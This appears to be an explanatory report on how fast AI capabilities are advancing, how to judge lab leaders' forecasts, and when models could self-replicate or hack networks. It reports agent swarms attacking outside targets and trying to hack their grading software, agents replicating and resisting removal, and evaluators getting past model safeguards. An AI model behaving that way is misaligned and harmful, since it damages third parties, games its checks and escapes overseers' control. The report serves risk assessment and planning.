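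By then he had made the objection more specific. He argued that checkable outcomes aren't enough, because models learn from so little of each attempt that they need to practise the same task thousands of times. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software to repair, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slow to learn to operate ordinary websites, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build copies of websites, and he expects AI to get good at building them, but nobody can copy an election campaign or a young company and rerun it a thousand times.

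The mathematics of 2026 is a good test of these arguments, because models that could only reproduce skills someone had trained into them should fail at problems nobody had solved. In September, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

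Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, suspected that the second model had help. He had spent a year on the problem with Alpöge, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He was concerned that OpenAI might have trained on those sessions, according to anaguma (2024) in *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. If OpenAI did, the model could have started from the team's unfinished ideas, which would reduce the credit it deserves. But the team had released proofs only of related problems, so there was no published solution to copy.

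These results refute the idea that models are limited to the tasks in their training. They weaken Patel's later argument much less, because mathematics is about as easy to practise and check as any subject can be. However, the first version of the Riemann proof is relevant to continual learning. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that it ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step, before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The first version was almost certainly too long for any model's context window, so Claude must have built on work it could store and look up later. Good records can therefore apparently replace a good deal of learning on long projects, at least in mathematics.

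Skills that are hard to check have improved less. Zvi, in *AI #195*, writes that AI persuasion barely advanced in 2026. He also reports that scores on TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of judgement in safety research, fall from one model to the next once a shortcut is removed. He concedes that the "right" answers may be matters of opinion. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central pre-training idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

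This is somewhat reassuring about dangers that require local knowledge or long experience of the physical world, but not about hacking, since developers can copy a computer network and let agents attack it as often as they like. Solving continual learning would also create a new safety problem, because evaluators test a model before release and assume its weights will stay the same. If each copy kept learning from its users, it could acquire a dangerous skill months after passing every test.

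### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even large gains in capability would change the world quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Each step depends on how fast people and institutions adapt, and caution slows it further wherever mistakes are dangerous. Hanania, who shares this view, says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that its supporters prefer market indicators to benchmark trends.

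Patel is also sceptical about the near term, but he calls this explanation "cope". Following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants find useful work in a new economy almost at once. He argues that a model with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes. He concludes that firms make little use of AI because it still can't do most of their work.

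Both explanations fit today's facts but lead to different forecasts. If organisations are the bottleneck, the effects will stay gradual even after models learn on the job. If missing abilities are the bottleneck, a breakthrough could bring decades of expected change within a few years.

Both probably apply to some degree. OpenAI reported in September that it had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, so people have taken up AI quickly, whatever they use it for. Adoption was fastest among OpenAI's own researchers. Before June 2026, their agents' total running time was less than the hours people worked, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday a person worked. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Recursive self-improvement needs adoption only within a few companies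 that are extremely keen on AI, so slow adoption in the rest of the economy would do little to delay it.

Slow adoption would give governments more time to prepare for harms that grow with use. They could write rules for AI in hospitals and courts, retrain workers, and limit how far banks or power grids depend on the same few models. They could also learn from early failures before many people were exposed to them.

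It would not change plans against misuse or escape, where the danger begins as soon as the capability exists. A criminal group needs only one capable model and can start using it without a lengthy procurement process.

Slow adoption could make misuse worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening the systems that attackers target rather than relying on safeguards in the model. But that requires hospitals, water companies and small firms to install new defences, and their own theory implies that such organisations change slowly. If attackers take up AI within months and defenders need years, the defenders have to start work earlier than they would if everyone adopted AI quickly.

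### Past claims of a plateau

In November 2024 Bloomberg and other news outlets reported that larger pre-training runs were bringing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic smaller gains than they had hoped. The reports were largely right about pre-training. Non-reasoning models were improving slowly on the ECI, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that the 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4. But the reports were wrong about AI as a whole, because developers had started to scale up reinforcement learning and the frontier began to rise more than twice as fast.

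Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) finds the same pattern in the airspeed record. Propeller planes approached their maximum speed, then jets replaced them and approached a higher one. The record stopped rising at around 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. A succession of methods can keep a trend going for a long time, but only if people find and fund each new method.

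The doubts returned in August 2025 with GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 25 minutes, against 20 for the previous best. One reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see any model getting close in time. None did, but by Naam's account Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, months later than forecast. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and put AGI a decade away. By December he was describing a "magnitude 9 earthquake" in his profession, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*.

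Statistical methods did no better. Early in 2026, a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would soon level off. Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model was well above their curve.

A poor record doesn't make the next such claim false. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form:

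> chance that the trend lasts at least t more years = T / (T + t)

T is the trend's age. Counting from 2019, T is seven years, so the chance of a change is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, within two years and 36% within four. But these figures depend on the starting date. The current, faster pace began with reasoning models in September 2024, and for a trend only 2.25 years old the chance of a change within two years is 47%. The change could also be an acceleration. And planners do know some of what drives this trend, including the limits on compute and money that should start to constrain it between 2027 and 2030. I'd use the formula mainly as a warning against certainty in either direction.

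A plateau would have to show up in more than one benchmark, because scores on any fixed test eventually flatten. More convincing evidence would be several developers' models getting flat scores on new tests where scores could still rise a lot, even after one of the developers had trained a much larger model. Success rates on real work, such as those from OpenAI, would also stop rising for a fixed mix of tasks. Progress would have to stall in the stronger models that companies keep internal too, which outsiders could learn only if the companies told them.

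A stall would also take a long time to recognise. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 was ten points above the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's trend line gave for November 2026. If no model ever beat that score, and the line kept rising 14 points a year with a range of the same width, the frontier would not fall below the range until about August 2027. If progress instead slowed to half its current rate, the frontier would stay within the range until about April 2028. A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would be almost finished by then if work started today.

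## Weighing what lab leaders and outside forecasters predict

A change in the pace of AI progress takes months to show up in public scores, but the people who run AI companies see their models before anyone else. Several of them have predicted when AI will have dangerous capabilities or automate AI research. Planners mostly see these predictions in headlines, which tend to give the earliest year and omit the conditions.

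### What lab leaders have said

Amodei has given the most dates for specific dangers. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing that July, he reported on six months of work with biosecurity experts, studying whether models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the models he expected in two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026), he saw "a substantial risk" that they would supply all the missing steps unless developers put appropriate safeguards in place. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported this as "as little as two years", omitting the third year and the condition about safeguards.

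In April 2024, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that ASL-4, the fourth of Anthropic's safety levels, could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". He said that a model at this level could be misused to greatly strengthen the offensive military capabilities of a state such as North Korea, China or Russia. Tests of autonomy would also show that models were "pretty close" to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild". The headline of This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, taken from Futurism, mentioned only 2025, the earliest year in his range, and omitted "pretty close".

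Amodei's 2026 statements are mostly about "powerful AI", his term for systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners and numerous enough to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out". Soon afterwards Patel published an interview with him as *We are near the end of the exponential*, a phrase Amodei used to mean that AI was close to that level. He put the chance of reaching it within ten years at 90%. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and half to doubt about whether models would master work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued to work for "a year or two longer", and that biological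 risks might soon follow the cyber risks already present.

Amodei's most alarming date came in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was imagining a more capable swarm that was about as misaligned, so his date is for when the damage becomes possible. He gave no probability that it would happen, and used the warning to argue for slowing development.

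Other leaders have mostly predicted when research will be automated. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), and set March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30% for 2027.

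Clark's target is harder than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, told The Guardian in *ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL* that people may have to decide sometime between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI improve itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

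### Making a prediction scorable

Most of these statements are too loosely worded to mark right or wrong. The Klein prediction is a good one to practise on, because it concerns a capability that safety planners care about and its window is half over. The table gives an easy and a hard version of each detail the prediction leaves open.

| What to settle | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
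| What the model copies | A small open model that testers hand it | Its own weights, which it must first steal |
| Where | A test network with planted weaknesses | The open internet, with defenders at work |
| Who pays for the machines | Testers supply an account with money in it | The model earns or steals what it needs |
| What counts as surviving | One copy starts running | Copies keep spreading for a month while people try to remove them |
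| Success rate | One attempt in ten | One attempt in two |

A model could pass every easy version years before it passed the hard ones, so a scorer has to choose which version to use before looking at the results.

Even a low success rate can be enough, because software can retry. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a model that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Survival is a stricter test. A sensible threshold for "survive in the wild" is that each copy produces more than one successor on average, the same condition an epidemic needs to grow. If each copy sets up a new one every ten days and defenders delete copies after five days on average, each copy leaves half a successor on average and the population dies out. If defenders take 20 days, each copy leaves two and the population grows.

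Next comes the probability. "Anywhere from 2025 to 2028" could mean an 80% chance that the level arrives in those four years, with 10% for earlier and 10% for later. Spread evenly, that is 20% a year, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 is 50%. Forecasters often use the Brier score:

> score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On this reading, Amodei's forecast scores 0.25 at the end of 2026 whether or not the level has arrived. At the end of 2028, when p reaches 90%, it will score 0.01 if the level has arrived and 0.81 if it hasn't. A forecast with such a wide window can't be shown wrong for years, and it gives planners little help in the meantime.

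Someone also has to judge whether the prediction came true. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no public definition in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, when the company was already treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. Anthropic announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, but outsiders had no published definition to check that against. Taken literally, then, the prediction cannot be judged true or false. Even for thresholds it has defined, Anthropic admits that ruling one out now takes assessments "more subjective than we would like".

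Giving a probability and a definition makes a forecast clearer, but people can still disagree about what it means. Readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to arrange a bet on whether there was a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. They got stuck on what counted as knowledge work, whether to include jobs created in the meantime, and how long to allow between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it.

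### Forecasts that have come due

In his Senate testimony, Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms doubled in efficiency every year. He didn't expect any of this to slow soon. Multiplied together, his figures imply that effective compute grows between 5.7-fold and 20-fold a year. 80,000 Hours currently estimates twelvefold growth, which is near the middle of that range.

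His warning about biology is harder to score because it applied only if developers didn't build safeguards. They did, so the lack of a catastrophe doesn't count against it. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, without being sure that the model needed them. The danger therefore became hard for a developer to dismiss at about the time he expected. Finding out whether models can supply every missing step requires testing them with their safeguards removed.

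Amodei did worse on programming. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. After the six months were up, Redwood Research judged in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the prediction had not come true. It estimated that AI wrote nearer 50% of the code that engineers merged into Anthropic's software, though including single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%.

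Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that his earlier prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. The writer of Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) had saved the quotation for a year, expecting it to look laughable, but concluded that Amodei was not exactly right and had mostly oversimplified.

The verdicts differ because he never specified whose code he meant or how to count it. He has since complained that people took "90% of the code" to mean 90% of programmers. He places several steps between the two, each much harder than the last: all of the code, then 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks, and only after that a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Planners using such a forecast should find out which step it refers to.

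OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had its research intern, defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim but is not independent evidence for it.

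Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on the success rate required, which its definition doesn't specify. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures in the discussion of Naam's argument would put agents' unaided success on a three-day task, or 24 working hours, at about 17%, though that is a long extrapolation. But "under human direction" allows for help along the way, and an agent that needs help can still count as an intern, so OpenAI met its goal as it defined it. It would probably have missed a goal, set in advance, of 50% success without help.

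OpenAI was much too cautious about when AI would make significant discoveries. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results came in autumn 2026, over a year before 2028.

Lab leaders overestimated how quickly AI would take over everyday programming and underestimated how quickly it would solve extremely hard problems with checkable answers. These are only a few cases and may not generalise. But breaking into a network is more like solving a hard problem with a checkable answer than like everyday programming, so the leaders' mistake about programming is a poor reason to discount warnings about hacking.

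### Forecasts still open

| Forecast | Made by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Anthropic | Early 2027 |
| Swarm able to take over the internet | Amodei | March to September 2027 |
| AI able to build its successor with no human involved | Clark | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Automated AI researcher, supervised by humans | OpenAI | March 2028 |
| ASL-4 | Amodei | 2025 to 2028 |
| AGI | Hassabis | 50% by 2030 |

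The first prediction, Anthropic's, will be due within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated it in terms that could be scored and gave it about a 6% chance. The same analysis treats systems this powerful as plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, so the low figure doesn't reflect general scepticism about AI. By January 2026 Amodei had added the words "considerably further out" to his forecast, so he may no longer hold the company's date very firmly.

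Assuming Clark's "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his two figures imply a 43% chance of success in 2028 if it hasn't happened by then (0.3/0.7). He expects the chance to rise steeply, which fits his view that progress feeds on itself.

Whether OpenAI's March 2028 date is plausible depends on how quickly agents' task horizon doubles. The company allowed 18 months between the intern and the researcher. If agents can now handle three-day tasks and their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, five doublings would bring them to 768 working hours, or between four and five months of work, which is about the length of a research project. At seven months per doubling, they would reach only about 143 hours, less than a month of work. OpenAI's date therefore depends on something close to the faster pace, and on that pace carrying over from tests to actual research.

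OpenAI's staff data show that agents still have much left to take over. In its September report, agents were handling so much troubleshooting that one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers. But high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

### What insiders know and what they want

Lab leaders' main advantage is access to unreleased models, which gives them several months of foresight. When Amodei talks about the next 6 to 12 months, he may have already seen a model do part of what he describes, but his 90% estimate for the next ten years rests on public trends. So insiders' dates deserve extra weight for 2027 but little for 2030.

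Lab leaders also have a lot to gain from being believed. Predictions of rapid progress attract investors, customers and staff. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's June warning about recursive self-improvement came while it and OpenAI were racing to go public, and after Anthropic had loosened its own safety rules. The Guardian observed that Kaplan went from physicist to AI billionaire in seven years. Predictions of danger can also help lab leaders, because they support calls for rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and they protect the speaker from the charge of having stayed silent. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

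Money can also lead to understatement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that the sums at stake tempt AI leaders to play down the risks, and there is some evidence for this. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the company's acceleration. OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too modest, even though a bolder one would have been better advertising. Self-interest therefore isn't enough to predict which way a given statement will be wrong.

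What forecasters do can indicate whether they believe their forecasts. Patel questioned Amodei about whether Anthropic was buying too little compute for a company that expected powerful AI within a few years. Buying cautiously is weak evidence of disbelief, because a company that spends as if its date were certain could go bankrupt if the date slips by a year. Behaviour on safety is harder to excuse. In September 2026 Altman and other OpenAI leaders described AI as entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. Days later, Anthropic staff warned publicly that they had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The companies were still going "full speed ahead", as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) put it in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. That may show insincerity, or only that each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops.

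One of those staff, Samuel Marks, said that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Senior people see more of the evidence and usually own more of the company, and either could explain their worry. People who already thought AI was dangerous were also more likely to join Anthropic.

Outside checks are a better way to judge lab leaders' predictions than guesses about their motives. In June, Anthropic warned that the next breakthrough was perhaps two years away, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that critics doubted the warning. METR's later assessment confirmed that progress had sped up, but did not settle what will happen by 2028.

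### How outsiders have done

AI researchers give much later dates in surveys than the companies do. In the latest large survey, from 2023, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median date was 2060. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after machines become better at everything, and that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The survey also predates reasoning models, and it is almost no help in predicting when a model will be able to break into a power company.

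Forecasting platforms react faster. On Metaculus, a site where thousands of people enter and revise probabilities, the expected wait for AGI has shrunk from 50 years to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

If forecasters use all the evidence, their next revision should be as likely to be later as earlier, because they will already have accounted for any predictable change. Years of revisions in one direction mean that the earlier forecasts responded too slowly. In its guide, 80,000 Hours made the same kind of mistake by expecting FrontierMath to last until 2030. Outsiders have also overestimated AI. Experts expected it to save developers time in METR's 2025 trial, but it slowed them down.

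Sarma and colleagues think too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to tell who forecasts well, and they want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies they make predictions about. Forecasts can also affect outcomes. For example, a predicted harm may not happen because the warning persuaded developers to build safeguards.

*AI 2027* is more useful to planners than most of these forecasts because it predicts intermediate steps. In Rodriguez's summary, the scenario runs from early 2025 to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, was talking about AGI by 2029 in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, recorded in September 2025, five months after the scenario was published.

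The scenario put a four-hour time horizon at the end of 2025, but it arrived some months late. Suppose the delay was three months. The milestone then took twelve months from the scenario's publication instead of about nine, which is three quarters of the predicted pace. If everything else in the scenario slips in proportion, AGI moves from the end of 2027 to about November 2028. For a safeguard that takes 18 months to build and should be ready six months before AGI, the latest start date moves from December 2025 to November 2026, which was last month.

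## Dating autonomous replication and cyberattack capability

Amodei's 2024 forecast covered both hacking and replication, and it makes sense to date them together. An AI system outside its developer's control needs computers to run on. If it can't pay for them, it has to break into other people's and stay on them while the owners try to remove it. Evaluators also have much better data on hacking than on replication, so progress in hacking is some of the best evidence about when replication will become possible.

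### The stages of replication

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to unfamiliar problems in the wild. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a narrower definition that is easier to test. An agent must set up a working copy of itself, including its weights and all the software it needs to run, on other machines without human supervision.

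The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, divides autonomous replication into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the copy, and keeping it running. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has simplified tasks for each stage. Some test whether a model can pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families.

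AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers results on 11 of the 20 families. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top five models that summer did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later stages of installing a copy and keeping access to the machine it ran on.

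A model that averages 60% across the stages is much less likely to complete the whole sequence. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With a 90% chance at each of the two early stages and 30% at each of the two later ones, it would still average 60% but would complete all four only 7% of the time.

Scores have probably risen a good deal since 2025. If success rates follow the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results, the rise from 5% to 60% in about 2.4 years implies 95% by around May 2027. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of the four stages would complete all of them 81% of the time. This projection uses only the pace up to 2025, and AI hacking ability has improved faster since then.

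The newer evidence is mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports tests in which models hacked and copied themselves, and considers two ways this could cause harm. A person could deliberately release a self-replicating agent, or an agent could start copying itself on its own initiative. Deliberate release will probably come first, because it doesn't require the model to misbehave. A person could also avoid having to obtain the weights by using an open-weight model, whose developer has already published them. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication by the end of 2025.

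*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) called the evidence on replication "speculative" and conflicting. It compared two studies. RepliBench tested many separate skills and found that models fell short of what they would need to replicate. The other study tested fewer but more integrated scenarios and found weak evidence that models could replicate. Neither showed a model replicating for long against realistic obstacles. Both studies date from 2025, so the review gives little idea of what the models of late 2026 can do.

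#### Why a copy might not survive

An evaluator usually stops once the copy is running, but in the real world people would then start trying to remove it. Cloud providers can close accounts, owners can wipe infected machines, and a developer that knows its model has escaped can ask governments and other companies to help find it. AISI notes that a model would also have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

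*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario somewhat closer to these conditions, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up computing power. But a scheduled process is much easier to withstand than a security team that changes its methods when the first attempt fails.

Hardware is another obstacle. The largest models need expensive specialised chips, so an escaped one could run on only a small share of the machines it broke into, and their owners would probably notice the missing capacity. Smaller models can run on many more machines but are worse at hacking. This obstacle is shrinking because each generation of small models can do more on the same hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that containment will become much harder once self-replication works on cheap machines.

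### How fast hacking ability has grown

AISI measures time horizons for hacking in roughly the way METR does for software, and mainly reports the 80% horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for the same period.

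Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach eight hours in about August 2027. But in spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed every attempt at the six tasks in the suite that take experts eight hours or more.

Those six tasks are too few to show whether the trend itself has sped up, and AISI had timed experts on only some of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

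AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack twice as often and also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed.

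AISI then spent five months building and securing a harder range, "Zero Energy", with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two such models had solved it.

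| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

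GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only a goal and did original security research to reach it, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, 29 times the limit in AISI's shorter tasks, so those tasks would have shown little of this ability.

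#### Was the jump as large as it looks?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt, which exaggerates the difference between the two models. When an attack has many steps, a modest gain in reliability at each step greatly increases the overall success rate. If an attack has 32 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. If each step works 99% of the time, it succeeds 72% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the effect is weaker in practice but still substantial.

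A broader test shows a smaller but still large improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the same two models on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so human experts may still be ahead on the most difficult attacks.

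Zero Energy was also easier than a well-run company network. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and some standard security features were off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI describing this as starting from "assumed compromise" in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the models can get into a network from outside.

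But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance. A bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could have helped, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves.

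The low cost makes even a modest success rate dangerous. If real defenders stopped 49 of every 50 attempts, each successful break-in would still cost an attacker only about $8,400 in model use, at $168 an attempt. An attacker who doesn't care which company they hit can spread the attempts over many targets, so no single defender would see more than a few failures.

#### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI raised its assessment of its models at about the same time. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical", the level above "High", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical. On release, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach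 that level.

OpenAI tested its safeguards and security more heavily and then released GPT-6 Astra widely. Planners can therefore no longer expect developers to withhold models that reach the Critical level. Attackers can now use GPT-6 Astra's full abilities if they get past its safeguards, and AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025.

#### When attackers will have open models this good

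Safeguards offer little protection once a comparable open-weight model exists, because anyone who downloads that model can remove its safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

GPT-6 Astra was publicly available by late September 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between late January and late April 2027. The older ten-month lag would put the date in late July. Haigh expects a match "during 2027". These dates could be too early, since AISI warns that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps at the frontier.

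Attackers are already using AI more. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims getting better at recognising and reporting them. The reported attacks included one on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that took down some of its online services for days.

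### The attack on Hugging Face

All these tests measure what models can do when an evaluator tells them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked real companies although no one had told them to.

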